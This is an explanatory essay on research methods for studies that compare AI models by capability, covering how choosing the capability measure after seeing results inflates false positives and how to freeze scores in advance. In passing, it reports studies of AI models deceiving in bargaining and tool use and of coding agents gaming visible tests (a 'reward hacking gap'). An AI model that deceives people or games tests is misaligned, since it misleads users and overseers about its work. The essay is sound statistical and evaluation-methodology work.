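# Fixing the capability measure before the results are seen in studies that compare AI models

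## What it means to compare models by capability

Researchers who study AI models often ask whether a behaviour changes as models become more capable. They give the same test to a set of models, record, for example, how often each one deceives or how strongly it prefers one task to another, and plot the results against a measure of each model's capability. No standard unit of capability exists, so researchers must choose among many measures. If they choose after analysing the behaviour, their choice can create a trend or hide one. They can guard against this by fixing the measure and every model's score before anyone relates the scores to the behaviour, and by also reporting a second, broader measure.

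Suppose a team tests twenty language models in a bargaining game and records each model's deception rate, the share of games in which it misstates what it has to sell. The team then finds two capability scores for each model, one from an exam-style benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and one from an index that combines many benchmarks. Both scores put sixteen of the models in the same relative order. The other four rank ninth to twelfth on the index but first to fourth on the exam, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar questions. Those four also deceive more than most of the models.

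Deception rises with capability when capability is measured by the exam. The correlation is 0.52, which passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. When capability is measured by the index, the correlation is 0.18, which could easily arise by chance with twenty models. The deception rates are the same in both comparisons, and either measure is defensible, since every developer reports the exam and the index is broader. A team that expected a trend would probably find the case for the exam persuasive and could choose it in good faith.

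### What the axis is for

A capability measure is any number that represents how able a model is. It is called the capability axis when it is the horizontal axis of a comparison across models or the predictor in a calculation. The outcome is whatever the study relates to capability, here the deception rate.

Studies that compare models by capability most often claim that something increases or decreases as capability rises. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. One outcome they measured was tedium aversion, meaning how much more often a model picks the shorter version of a job when the work is dull, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it is creative, such as inventing metaphors. Tedium aversion rose with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite published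 by a firm that tests AI models. The 20 models' scores ranged from 12 to 57. Such a finding is also a rough forecast that the next, more capable model will show more of the behaviour.

Other studies measure capability so that they can rule it out as an explanation, since a model might do well on a safety test merely because it does well on everything. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and averaged two knowledge tests into a capability score. That score alone had a correlation of 0.60 with success on a separate set of retail tasks. To test whether the safety scores predicted anything more, they ranked the models on every variable, subtracted from the safety and task ranks whatever the capability rank predicted, and correlated the remainders. None of the three safety scores they could check this way showed a significant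 correlation, and the largest was 0.23 in absolute value. With about 19 models, the analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it may have missed a real link. They also note that their capability score covers static knowledge but not planning or tool use. A different capability score would have subtracted something different from the safety and task ranks.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses the capability axis to show that its new teamwork score measures more than capability. Across 17 models, seven of the score's eight dimensions correlate strongly with capability (0.75 to 0.95), but the eighth has a weak negative correlation (−0.34). Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest Artificial Analysis score of the 17 but ranks fourth in teamwork.

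### The usual axes

Six kinds of capability measure account for most of the choices open to a researcher.

- A single benchmark gives the share of questions a model answers correctly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice tasks across school and professional subjects; GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.
- A composite index turns many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks.
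- Arena Elo is a rating from human votes: visitors to a website compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and a formula like the one for chess ratings converts wins and losses into points.
- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, which outsiders often have to estimate.
- Release date needs no test at all, but it stands in for everything that changed in the field over the same months.
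- The task horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.

These measures largely agree. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 within a subject category and 0.68 across categories. Part of that agreement comes from the spread of the models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark that spans a long period will correlate with the others even if they rank current models differently. Two measures with a correlation near 0.7 can also relate very differently to an outcome. In the invented case, the exam and the index have a rank correlation of 0.71. If the outcome's correlation with the exam is 0.52, its correlation with the index could mathematically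 be anywhere between −0.23 and 0.97.

The measures also differ in what an increase of a given size means. The forum essay *General capability* observes that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a very large increase in ability, or the reverse. An Elo gap gives the chance that one model beats another, but has no meaning outside such contests. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as arbitrary. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and may revisit those anchors. Readers therefore can't interpret a statement such as "deception rises by two points for each point of capability" without knowing the scale.

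The usable measures of capability also change over time. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues chose the Artificial Analysis index because many of their models had saturated MMLU, scoring so close to its ceiling that it no longer separated them. The teamwork study left out GPQA because most of its models no longer have a reported score. The index itself changes too. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Claude Opus 5 first on version 4.1.1 with a score of 63. By 22 October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led the teamwork study's 17 models with only 57.6 on version 4.3.2, probably because Artificial Analysis had made the coding tasks harder in version 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, with nine component tests and new category weights, so "the Artificial Analysis index" without a version number can refer to several different scales.

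### Correlation, p-values and false positives

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together. Pearson's coefficient, written r, measures how well a straight line fits the points:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a model's capability and outcome, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all models. Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how well the two orders agree. When no models tie, it reduces to 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In the invented case, four models each rank eight places higher on the exam than on the index, and the eight models they overtake each rank four places lower. The squared differences sum to 384, so with n = 20, ρ is 0.71.

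The two coefficients can differ because a single extreme model strongly affects Pearson's but has little effect on Spearman's. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* shows this with 100 unrelated observations and one added outlier. Pearson's coefficient rises as the outlier moves away from the rest, while Spearman's is insensitive to the distance.

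In place of the definition it criticises, the blog post *A bad definition of statistical significance* (2015) defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The exam correlation of 0.52 has a p-value of about 0.02, so if deception had nothing to do with exam scores, about two in a hundred sets of twenty models would still show a correlation at least that far from zero. The correlation with the index has a p-value of about 0.45. A false positive is a significant result where no real relation exists, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of analyses a researcher could have chosen from.

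The tedium result shows how close real studies can come to the threshold for statistical significance. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis, which repeats an analysis with one choice changed, by leaving out one family of models at a time. The trend was weakest without Google's Gemini models, where Pearson's r was 0.49 (p = 0.05) and Spearman's ρ was 0.40 (p = 0.11). They consider Pearson's more illuminating because it takes account of the size of the differences. Others would prefer Spearman's because an index point has no fixed size. Both reasons are fair. The trend is positive on either measure, but whether it is at the 0.05 threshold or falls short of it depends on which coefficient the reader trusts.

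### Forking paths

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) names this kind of freedom after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Gelman had earlier written of "fishing expeditions", but he and Loken came to regret the word because it suggests a researcher who tries test after test and keeps the best. They were concerned about researchers who run one sensible analysis but would have run a different, equally sensible one had the data come out differently. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ the set of analysis choices. Preregistration fixes φ in advance. If a researcher looks at the data first and lets the choices depend on it, the test becomes T(y; φ(y)), and the p-value loses its usual meaning because it rests on what would have happened with other data.

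In a capability comparison, the analysis choices φ include the choice of capability measure. Gelman and Loken cite a warning from Humphreys and colleagues that applies closely here. A researcher with several reasonable measures may suppose, perhaps correctly, that the one with a significant result is the least noisy, and then mistakenly draw conclusions from that one alone.

An analysis is confirmatory if the researcher fixes it before the data can shape it, and exploratory otherwise. Gelman and Loken do not rank one above the other, and they write that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time. They object to reporting exploratory results with p-values as if the analysis had been confirmatory.

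### Choosing, locking and recording

When people say a study "fixed its capability measure in advance", they may mean that the team chose the measure early, locked the scores early, or put both on public record. A team can do any one of these without the others.

Researchers who choose a capability index as the axis of comparison before analyzing outcomes must still decide which version of the index to use, which day's table to take scores from, and which entry to use for each model. The last decision arises because a model can have entries at more than one reasoning setting. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* uses index scores at each model's highest reasoning setting, the mode in which the model works longest on a problem before it answers. Only 10 of the 17 models also have an entry at the setting the study ran, and for those 10 the correlation with the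 teamwork score is 0.85.

The team saves one capability score per model, along with the version of the measure and the retrieval date, and uses that table throughout so that later changes to the website don't affect the comparison. From here on, "freeze" means to fix the measure, its version and every model's score before computing any relation between the scores and the outcome.

A team can fix its capability measure in private before seeing the results, but outsiders then can't verify that it did. Wang, Han and colleagues wrote down hypotheses and analysis rules before each stage of data collection. They class all their analyses as exploratory because their notes have no independent time stamp and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

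Preregistration supplies the public record. According to Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers who preregister specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan in a discoverable repository before they observe the outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. Benchmark scores are usually public long before a study begins, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that preregistration can still help when the data already exist. For a capability comparison, the team must preregister before seeing how the scores relate to the outcome.

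A public record can also be too vague to constrain the analysis. Bakker and colleagues give the example of a plan to "use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale", which leaves researchers free to drop items or combine them in whatever way suits the result. "We will compare models by a standard capability benchmark" is vague in the same way, since both the exam and the index would satisfy it. Their list of 29 researcher degrees of freedom, the open choices that can distort a result, includes choosing among different definitions of a predictor that the researcher observes but does not manipulate, as capability is here.

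A plan specific enough to constrain a study names a primary measure, which determines the study's conclusion, and a secondary measure, which the researchers always report but cannot substitute for the primary. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) roughly follows this approach. It examines how far the models in published papers trail the best available ones. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered the study on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, and use the ECI as the main scale, with Arena Elo and the Artificial Analysis index as sensitivity scales.

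If the team with the bargaining game had named the index as its primary measure and the exam as its secondary one, its paper would have reported no clear trend, with the exam's 0.52 printed beside the index's 0.18. The team could still argue that the exam measures something the index misses, but that would be an exploratory finding that should be tested on a fresh set of models.

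## How choosing the axis afterwards produces false findings

The team with the bargaining game had only two capability measures to choose between, but even that choice can make a false finding more likely. The size of the increase depends on how many measures the team would have accepted and how closely those measures agree, and both effects can be calculated.

### The chance of a false trend

Suppose deception has no relation to capability on any axis. A test at the 0.05 threshold will still give a significant result 5% of the time, and a non-significant one with probability 0.95. If the team can choose among K axes that are unrelated to one another, all K tests are non-significant with probability 0.95^K. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

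1 − 0.95^K

If there is no real trend and the tests are independent, the chance of finding at least one trend significant at the 5% level is 5% with one axis, about 10% with two, 30% with seven and 40% with ten. A team that would report only a rising trend has a 2.5% chance of a false finding with one axis and about 16% with seven.

The team can face this risk without running all seven tests. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated 12 ways of turning a non-significant result into a significant one, and note that the false-positive rate depends on how many tests researchers would have been willing to run. A team that stops at the first significant axis therefore has the same rate as a team that tries all seven and keeps the best. Gelman and Loken are concerned with researchers who run a single analysis but let the data guide it. For these researchers, 30% is the maximum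 rate, which they would reach only if their judgement always led them to a significant axis when one existed.

Real capability axes are correlated, so their tests tend to succeed or fail together, and choosing among them inflates the false-positive rate less than choosing among independent tests would. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated a simple experiment with 20 observations in each of two groups and two outcome measures correlated at 0.50. The researcher could test either measure or their average. In 15,000 simulated samples with no true effect, at least one of the three tests was significant 9.5% of the time, compared with the 14% expected from three independent tests.

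That simulation varied the choice of outcome, but correlation is symmetric, so choosing between two axes for one outcome inflates false positives just as choosing between two outcomes on one axis does. Stefan and Schönbrodt also simulated the choice of predictor, with 3, 5 or 10 candidates correlated with one another at 0, 0.3 or 0.8. False positives became more common with more candidates and less common with higher correlations, and the effects were similar to those of choosing among outcomes.

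A normal approximation gives the corresponding rates for capability axes. With two axes correlated at 0.7, roughly the bargaining team's situation, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8%. With seven axes, it is about 18% if every pair is correlated at 0.7 and about 11% if every pair is correlated at 0.9, which is still more than double the nominal 5%.

Testing more models would not lower these rates. Stefan and Schönbrodt varied the sample size from 30 to 300 and found that larger samples did not protect against this kind of selection. More models do limit the size of a false trend, because the smallest significant correlation falls from about 0.44 with 20 models to about 0.20 with 100.

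K is also easy to undercount. One index can supply several axes if the team can choose its version or each entry's reasoning setting, and the choice between Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients doubles the number of tests. If the index is a composite, the team could also drop a component benchmark that seems out of place. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated a close parallel, in which a researcher removes ill-fitting items from a questionnaire scale and repeats the test after each removal, once with the shortened scale and once with the removed item alone. False positives rose steeply as the researcher removed more items.

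Researchers have the same freedom when they use capability as a control, as in the studies that try to rule it out as an explanation. Simmons and colleagues showed the danger in a real experiment on students. Those who had heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their own birth dates, than those who had heard another song (p = 0.040). The result depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, one of many variables the researchers had collected, and without that adjustment p was 0.33. A team with several capability scores could likewise find one that leaves a safety score looking informative after adjustment, or one that makes the same safety score look redundant.

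### Why closely related axes can disagree

Researchers may reasonably feel that the choice hardly matters when two axes have a correlation of 0.9. The mathematics of three correlations shows how much it can still matter. Let r1 be the correlation between outcome Y and axis A, r2 the correlation between axes A and B, and r3 the correlation between Y and B. The three numbers can't take arbitrary values, because a table of correlations computed from one set of models must have a determinant of at least zero:

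1 + 2·r1·r2·r3 − r1² − r2² − r3² ≥ 0

Solving this for r3 gives the range that Haddadi, Nayebi and Aref (2009), in *On The Positive Definiteness of Polarity Coincidence Correlation Coefficient Matrix*, state in their work on signal processing:

r1·r2 − √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)) ≤ r3 ≤ r1·r2 + √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²))

The range also has a geometric meaning. *When is correlation transitive?* treats correlation as an inner product, which makes each correlation the cosine of the angle between two variables. A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees, and a correlation of 0.90 to about 26 degrees. If Y is 63 degrees from A, and B is 26 degrees from A, then B can be anywhere from 37 to 89 degrees from Y, and at 90 degrees the correlation would be zero.

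Suppose that in a study of 20 models, the outcome has a correlation of r1 = 0.45 with the first capability axis, which is just significant (p = 0.046). If the correlation between the first axis and a second one is r2 = 0.90, the outcome's correlation with the second axis, r3, must lie within r1·r2 ± √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)) = 0.405 ± 0.389, or between 0.02 and 0.79. The trend could almost vanish on the second axis or be much stronger than on the first. If r2 = 0.97, the range narrows to between 0.22 and 0.65. A correlation of 0.22 with 20 models has a p-value of about 0.35, so a result can be significant on one axis and not on the other even when the two are nearly interchangeable.

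The extremes of these ranges are possible but unlikely. If the part of B that A does not share is unrelated to the outcome, the correlation with B will fall around r1·r2. When r2 = 0.90, this is 0.405, just below the 0.44 needed for significance, and the result on B will be non-significant about two times in three. When r2 = 0.97, it will still be non-significant slightly more than half the time. A result that only just passes the threshold on one axis will therefore often fail on another, even when nothing in the data is unusual.

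A strong result depends much less on the choice of axis. If the outcome's correlation with the first axis is 0.80, its correlation with any second axis that correlates with the first at 0.90 must be at least 0.46, which is still significant with 20 models.

A numerical example supports the warning, cited by Gelman and Loken, against trusting whichever measure comes out significant. Random error in a capability score weakens its correlations. Suppose the true correlation between ability and the outcome is 0.50, and two measures differ only in reliability, the share of the variation in their scores that reflects ability. The expected correlation would be about 0.47 for a measure with a reliability of 0.9 and about 0.45 for one with a reliability of 0.8. With 20 models, the difference between the two observed correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.11 from chance alone, four times the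 expected difference. The outcome data are therefore a very poor guide to which measure is better.

### Exaggerated trends

Choosing the axis afterwards also makes a reported trend look stronger than it is. With 20 models and no true relation, an observed correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The highest correlation across seven axes then averages about 0.31 if the axes are unrelated, and about 0.17 if they correlate with one another at 0.7. A team that reports the highest correlation as if it had tried only one axis adds this bias to its estimate.

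The significance threshold exaggerates trends in a second way. With 20 models, a correlation must reach 0.44 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.20, every significant positive result is more than twice the true value. Fixing the axis in advance removes the first bias but not this one, which remains whenever teams publish only their significant results. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to the disclosure rules they propose, which cannot reveal studies that researchers never report.

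An exaggerated trend also makes a poor forecast. If a team picked the axis with the steepest trend, the next generation of models will probably show less of the behaviour than the fitted line predicts, even if the trend is real.

### Models from one developer

All of these calculations assume that the models are independent, but a set of 20 models often contains several from each of a few developers. Models from one developer may share training data, methods and sometimes a base model, so they tend to resemble one another in capability and behaviour. A fourth model from the same family therefore adds much less information than the first model from a new family.

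A standard approximation shows the size of the loss. If each developer contributes m models, the effective number of independent models is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρx·ρy)

where ρx is the share of the variation in capability that lies between developers and ρy is the same share for the outcome. Take five developers with four models each, and let both shares be 0.7. The 20 models are then worth about eight independent ones, and a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be significant. A researcher who treats them as 20 separate cases will report correlations of 0.5 as significant far too often.

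Fixing the capability measure in advance does not reduce this problem, which affects every axis. Researchers can reduce it by averaging near-duplicates before they compute correlations. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, a study of how to combine benchmark scores, Lin and Lin (2026) group 354 model configurations into 316 release groups and average the scores within each group before comparing rankings. Averaging by developer would reduce the problem further but could leave very few cases. Leaving out one family at a time, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues did in their study of tedium aversion, shows whether the trend depends on a single family, but it does not correct the p-value.

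### Correcting for the choice

A team that wants to choose the axis after seeing the results can compensate by requiring stronger evidence. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With seven axes, the threshold becomes 0.05/7, or about 0.007. For 20 models, this raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.44 to about 0.58. If the true correlation with a given axis is 0.50, the chance of detecting it falls from about 60% to about a third, although the team could still find a significant correlation on one of the other six axes.

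The correction is stricter than necessary when axes are correlated, because it treats seven overlapping tests as seven separate ones. Simmons and colleagues rejected it because researchers have so many small choices that nobody can say how many tests to correct for, and picking a number adds another choice. In a capability comparison, a team could count two axes because it plotted two, or seven because it had seven available.

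A permutation test handles the overlap better. It uses random reshuffles of the data to find out how large the biggest correlation across all the axes tends to be when no relation exists. The team proceeds as follows:

1. List every axis it would be willing to report, and put the scores in a table with one row per model.
2. Compute the outcome's correlation with each axis, and record the largest in absolute value.
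3. Shuffle the outcome values among the models at random, leaving each model's row of capability scores intact.
4. Recompute all the correlations and record the largest again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 9,999.
6. Count the shuffles whose largest correlation was at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the corrected p-value.

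Shuffling breaks the link between capability and outcome but preserves the correlations among the axes. The test controls the overall error rate because, as *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* explains, one or more statistics exceed a threshold if and only if the largest does. With 20 models and seven axes that correlate with one another at 0.7, the best axis must reach a correlation with the outcome of about 0.55. If the axes correlate at 0.9, it must reach about 0.52. Both thresholds are lower than the 0.58 that Bonferroni requires, but well above the 0.44 for a single axis fixed in advance.

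Some models usually lack scores on some axes, so the correlations are based on different numbers of models, and the largest may not be the strongest evidence. For example, a correlation of 0.50 has a p-value of 0.025 with 20 models but 0.10 with 12. The team should then record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest correlation. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024) recommends this version, called minP, for analysis choices in general.

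One study tested the minP correction for multiple analyses on hospital data about oxygen levels during brain surgery and complications afterwards. Five decisions, such as how to treat missing values and whether to average oxygen readings by mean or median, gave 48 ways to run the analysis. To measure false positives, the researchers replaced the real complications with random ones and ran all 48 analyses on 1,000 such datasets at each sample size. Without correction, at least one analysis was significant in about 70% of datasets with 100 patients and 76% of those with 3,000. minP kept this rate at the intended 5%, while the Bonferroni correction was stricter than necessary. In the analyses of the real complications, minP also retained more significant results than Bonferroni.

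The shuffle test assumes that the cases are exchangeable if capability and the outcome are unrelated, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* notes for the same test in brain imaging. Models from a few developers don't meet that assumption, because models from the same developer resemble each other and shuffling them freely breaks up that pattern. A team could shuffle only within developers, but it would then be testing the narrower claim that capability and the outcome are related among each developer's models.

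Both corrections also leave open what a significant result means. In the invented case, the Bonferroni correction for two axes doubles the exam's p-value from about 0.019 to 0.038, which is still significant. The link between deception and exam scores may well not be due to chance, but it may come from the four models that probably trained on similar questions. The corrected result supports the claim that deception is related to at least one of the two measures, but not the broader claim that deception rises with capability. A team that names its measure in advance has to decide which of those claims it intends to test.

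### Reporting every defensible axis

A team can also avoid choosing one axis by running a multiverse analysis, which reports the results of every combination of analysis choices the team considers defensible. For example, seven axes, two correlation coefficients and two reasoning settings would give 28 results. A specification-curve analysis plots such results in order of size and can include a permutation test of a summary statistic such as their median.

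Either method removes selective reporting among the listed analyses without requiring a decision in advance. However, Mandl and colleagues observe that the results may conflict and leave the paper without a clear conclusion. They also criticise the use of the median, with an example in which 99 unsuitable analyses miss a real effect and one suitable analysis finds it. The median is then zero, and a test based on it will almost certainly miss the effect. Their preferred minP test would probably detect the effect because it uses the strongest result. For capability, this sensitivity to a single result is an equally important weakness, because one contaminated benchmark can also make the test positive.

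The result also depends on which measures are on the list. A team that includes five mathematics benchmarks and one measure of general ability in effect counts mathematics five times. Lin and Lin measured a related effect in composite scores by adding exact duplicates of existing benchmark results. Models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when every listing counted equally, but 0.63 places when the weighting reduced the influence of similar benchmarks. A multiverse of capability axes has no such weighting unless its designers add one, and they can choose what to include after seeing the results just as easily as they could choose a single axis.

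A team can also avoid false findings by exploring freely on one set of models, choosing an axis, and then testing only that axis on a second set. Splitting 20 models in half is a poor option, because a correlation among 10 models must reach 0.63 to be significant. Waiting for new models takes longer but doesn't reduce the statistical power of the original set. The second test must keep the same axis, because Simmons and colleagues warn that a follow-up with different measures gives researchers the same freedom again. Their own false findings about songs and age came from two experiments that appeared to support each other.

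Freezing the measure is simpler than using these methods. It leaves the threshold at 0.44, requires no special test and produces one answer. However, the team must commit to a measure before it knows how well the measure works, and freezing does not correct a bad choice.

### When a late choice does no harm

When a team chooses its capability measure matters less than what information it uses to choose. If it finds halfway through a study that most of its models score close to the ceiling on an exam, it can switch to a harder one without raising the false-positive rate, as long as it bases the switch only on the capability scores. The analysis choices, φ in Gelman and Loken's notation, then do not depend on the outcome data. The same applies to replacing a measure that lacks scores for half the models.

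The team could even look at the deception rates with the model names removed, for example to check whether they vary enough to analyse. A permutation test shuffles these same rates, so a choice based on the rates alone would be the same in every shuffle. But if the names are attached, people who work with language models can see a trend without calculating anything, because they know roughly which models are the most capable.

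Some late choices don't change the result. Epoch AI could move the two anchors of its index, and this would stretch or shift the whole scale but leave every correlation the same. Spearman's coefficient also stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the models' order. A choice between axes is also fairly safe when the relation is very strong, as in the case where a correlation of 0.80 ensured a significant result on any closely related axis. Gelman and Loken say more generally that multiple possible analyses are not a huge problem when real differences and samples are large and measurements are precise. Comparisons of 20 models seldom meet all of these conditions.

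Choosing the axis late does no harm if the team openly reports the choice as exploratory. If the team writes "we tried seven axes, and deception rose clearly on one of them", readers can discount the p-value accordingly, and the next team knows which axis to choose in advance.

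## How to freeze capability scores, step by step

Freezing capability scores takes more than naming a measure in advance, because one measure can still give several scores for the same model. The steps below produce a single table with one score per model, and a dated public record that the table existed before anyone compared it with the outcome.

1. Choose the primary measure and write down why it suits the claim.
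2. Take every score from one source, one version and one day.
3. Match each score to the model setting that the study will run.
4. Write rules for models without a score and for models released later.
5. Save the table and compute its hash, a short fingerprint of the file.
6. Register the table and the analysis plan with a third party.
7. Keep the outcome data apart from the scores until the registration is complete.
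8. Log every later change, and amend the measure only under a rule that ignores the outcome.

### Choosing the measure

The right capability measure depends on the claim the team wants to test. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked features one at a time, but not the tests that checked the same features in combination. The researchers subtracted the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones and called the difference the reward hacking gap. They plotted this gap against MMLU scores, which they used as a "coarse proxy" for general capability, and found smaller gaps in models with higher scores.

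In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often nine models deceive when using tools, writing code and working through long projects, with and without an inducement such as a threat or a reward. They measured capability with a separate benchmark from Artificial Analysis for each kind of task: τ³-Banking for tool use, SciCode for coding and Briefcase for long projects. Under inducement, models with higher scores generally deceived less in tool use but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in coding. In long projects, the average deception rate under inducement was 87%, which left little room for the rate to vary with capability.

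MMLU suits a claim about general capability, and SciCode suits a narrower one, such as "better coders deceive more when they code". But matching each task to its own benchmark makes the three tasks harder to compare. The trends in tool use and coding may point in opposite directions because the tasks differ or because the benchmarks do, and with nine models a weak trend may also be due to chance. Plotting all three outcomes against one general measure, named in advance as the secondary measure, would remove the difference in benchmarks.

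A matched benchmark can also overlap with the outcome. Nearly every model in SpecBench passes nearly all the visible tests, so the reward hacking gap is close to the share of hidden tests that a model fails. Plotting that gap against a coding benchmark would therefore come close to plotting coding ability against itself. MMLU avoids most of that overlap, but more capable models would probably fail fewer hidden tests even if no model gamed the tests.

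Before committing to a measure, the team should use the capability scores, without any outcome data, to check that it covers its models and distinguishes between them. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* leaves out GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, for lack of scores. The measures it keeps differ in how strongly they correlate with its teamwork score, at 0.92 for both the Artificial Analysis index and Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, but only 0.76 for LMArena's ratings from human votes.

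The written reason can be short. The team with the bargaining game might write: "Our claim concerns general capability, and the index has scores for all twenty models, with wide differences between them." A reader can check each part of that sentence, and none of it depends on which models deceived.

### Source, version and date

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the model Kimi K3 at 60 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, retrieved on 29 September. The teamwork study lists the same model at 43.6 on version 4.3.2, retrieved on 22 October. Both scores are for the highest reasoning setting, but the test changed between versions, so the scores are on different scales.

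Mixing scores from the two versions could erase a correlation. AgentPerturb measures how much performance ten models lose when one of their inputs is incomplete, cluttered or wrong. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation between capability and robustness is about 0.30 on APEX-Agents, the first of its two benchmarks, which covers work in banking, consulting and law. If only Kimi K3's score came from the later version, the model would fall from third to eighth of the ten in capability, and the correlation would be about −0.02. On Toolathlon, the second benchmark, the same error would only lower the correlation from 0.36 to 0.32. None of these correlations is statistically significant with ten models, but the change on APEX-Agents is larger than many effects that researchers report.

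A team can easily mix scores from different versions of a source if it builds its table in September and adds a model in October, after the website has moved to another version. To be safe, the team should either retrieve every score again on the day it changes the table or leave the late model out. It should also save a copy of the source page, since the publisher may not keep old versions online.

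The frozen table should also record the source of each score, because organisations often publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Among groups of results from more than one organisation, 51.9% differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. The paper also traces each score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A frozen table should identify its scores at least that precisely.

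### Reasoning settings and harnesses

A capability score should come from the same reasoning setting as the behavioural test. The teamwork study ran each model at the lightest setting its developer offers, but its index scores are for the highest setting. The correlation was 0.92 for all 17 models and 0.85 for the 10 that have an index entry at the setting the study ran. The mismatch in settings may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures also cover different models. Computing both correlations for the same 10 models would isolate the effect of the mismatch.

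The setting also affects the outcome, and the effect differs between models. At high reasoning effort, five of the six models tested gained between 2.7 and 5.7 points for teamwork, while Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7. A capability score from one setting and an outcome from another therefore come from what are in effect two different systems.

In AgentPerturb, Xu, Han and colleagues used the highest published score in each model family because their records did not give the effort setting for every model. They call the analysis exploratory. Applying one rule to every model is better than choosing case by case, and using the highest score does little harm if the models rank in the same order at every setting. But it overrates any model that ran at a lower setting than the one used for its published score. A team can avoid this problem by logging the exact model name, release and reasoning setting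 when it runs the test. The teamwork study needed such a log to choose between two releases of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and used the September entry because the team had run that release.

The harness can change a score even more than the reasoning setting. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, define the harness as everything around a fixed model that affects its score, including the prompts, the token limit and the program that reads the answers. They tested Qwen3-14B on questions about ageing. It scored 20.3% with its reasoning mode off, and 54.0% and 54.5% with two harnesses found by an automated search.

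The higher scores are not better measures of capability. Giving the same label every time would have scored 53.9%. The two harnesses led the model to answer "Yes" in 94.6% and 98.2% of its readable answers to the questions about mortality. In an earlier case with a smaller model, Xu and Chen found that one configuration had produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions, so its score reflected the answer format, not what the model knew.

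The best source of capability scores is one that ran every model in the same harness, at the setting the study will use. If no such source exists, the team can run the benchmark itself. If it doesn't, it should apply one fallback rule to all models, such as "the highest published setting", and report how many scores match the setting used in the study.

Published scores often lack the details needed for this check. Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to disclose, among other things, the temperature (how randomly the model chooses words), the token limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined were missing at least one of the minimal fields. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same result, the developers had filled in none of these fields and the outside parties had filled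 in 16.6%.

Every field on an Evaluation Card is optional because Reuel and colleagues want partial records to remain useful. They also leave commitments made before a run to preregistration systems. A complete card documents how a team produced its scores, but the team still needs a separate record of when it chose them.

### Missing scores and later models

The team decides what to do about missing scores before it sees the outcome, so that it can't drop the models that spoil a trend and find a reason for each. It can exclude models without a score, test them itself or estimate their scores from other benchmarks, as long as it states its choice in advance.

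Excluding models with missing scores is simplest, but models are rarely missing at random. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models 15 questions about their own treatment, such as shutdown or loss of memory. Three of them, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Hung had decided beforehand to analyze only complete cases, name every model dropped, and describe each estimate as conditional on the omission. That rule dealt with missing outcomes, but it would work equally well for missing capability scores.

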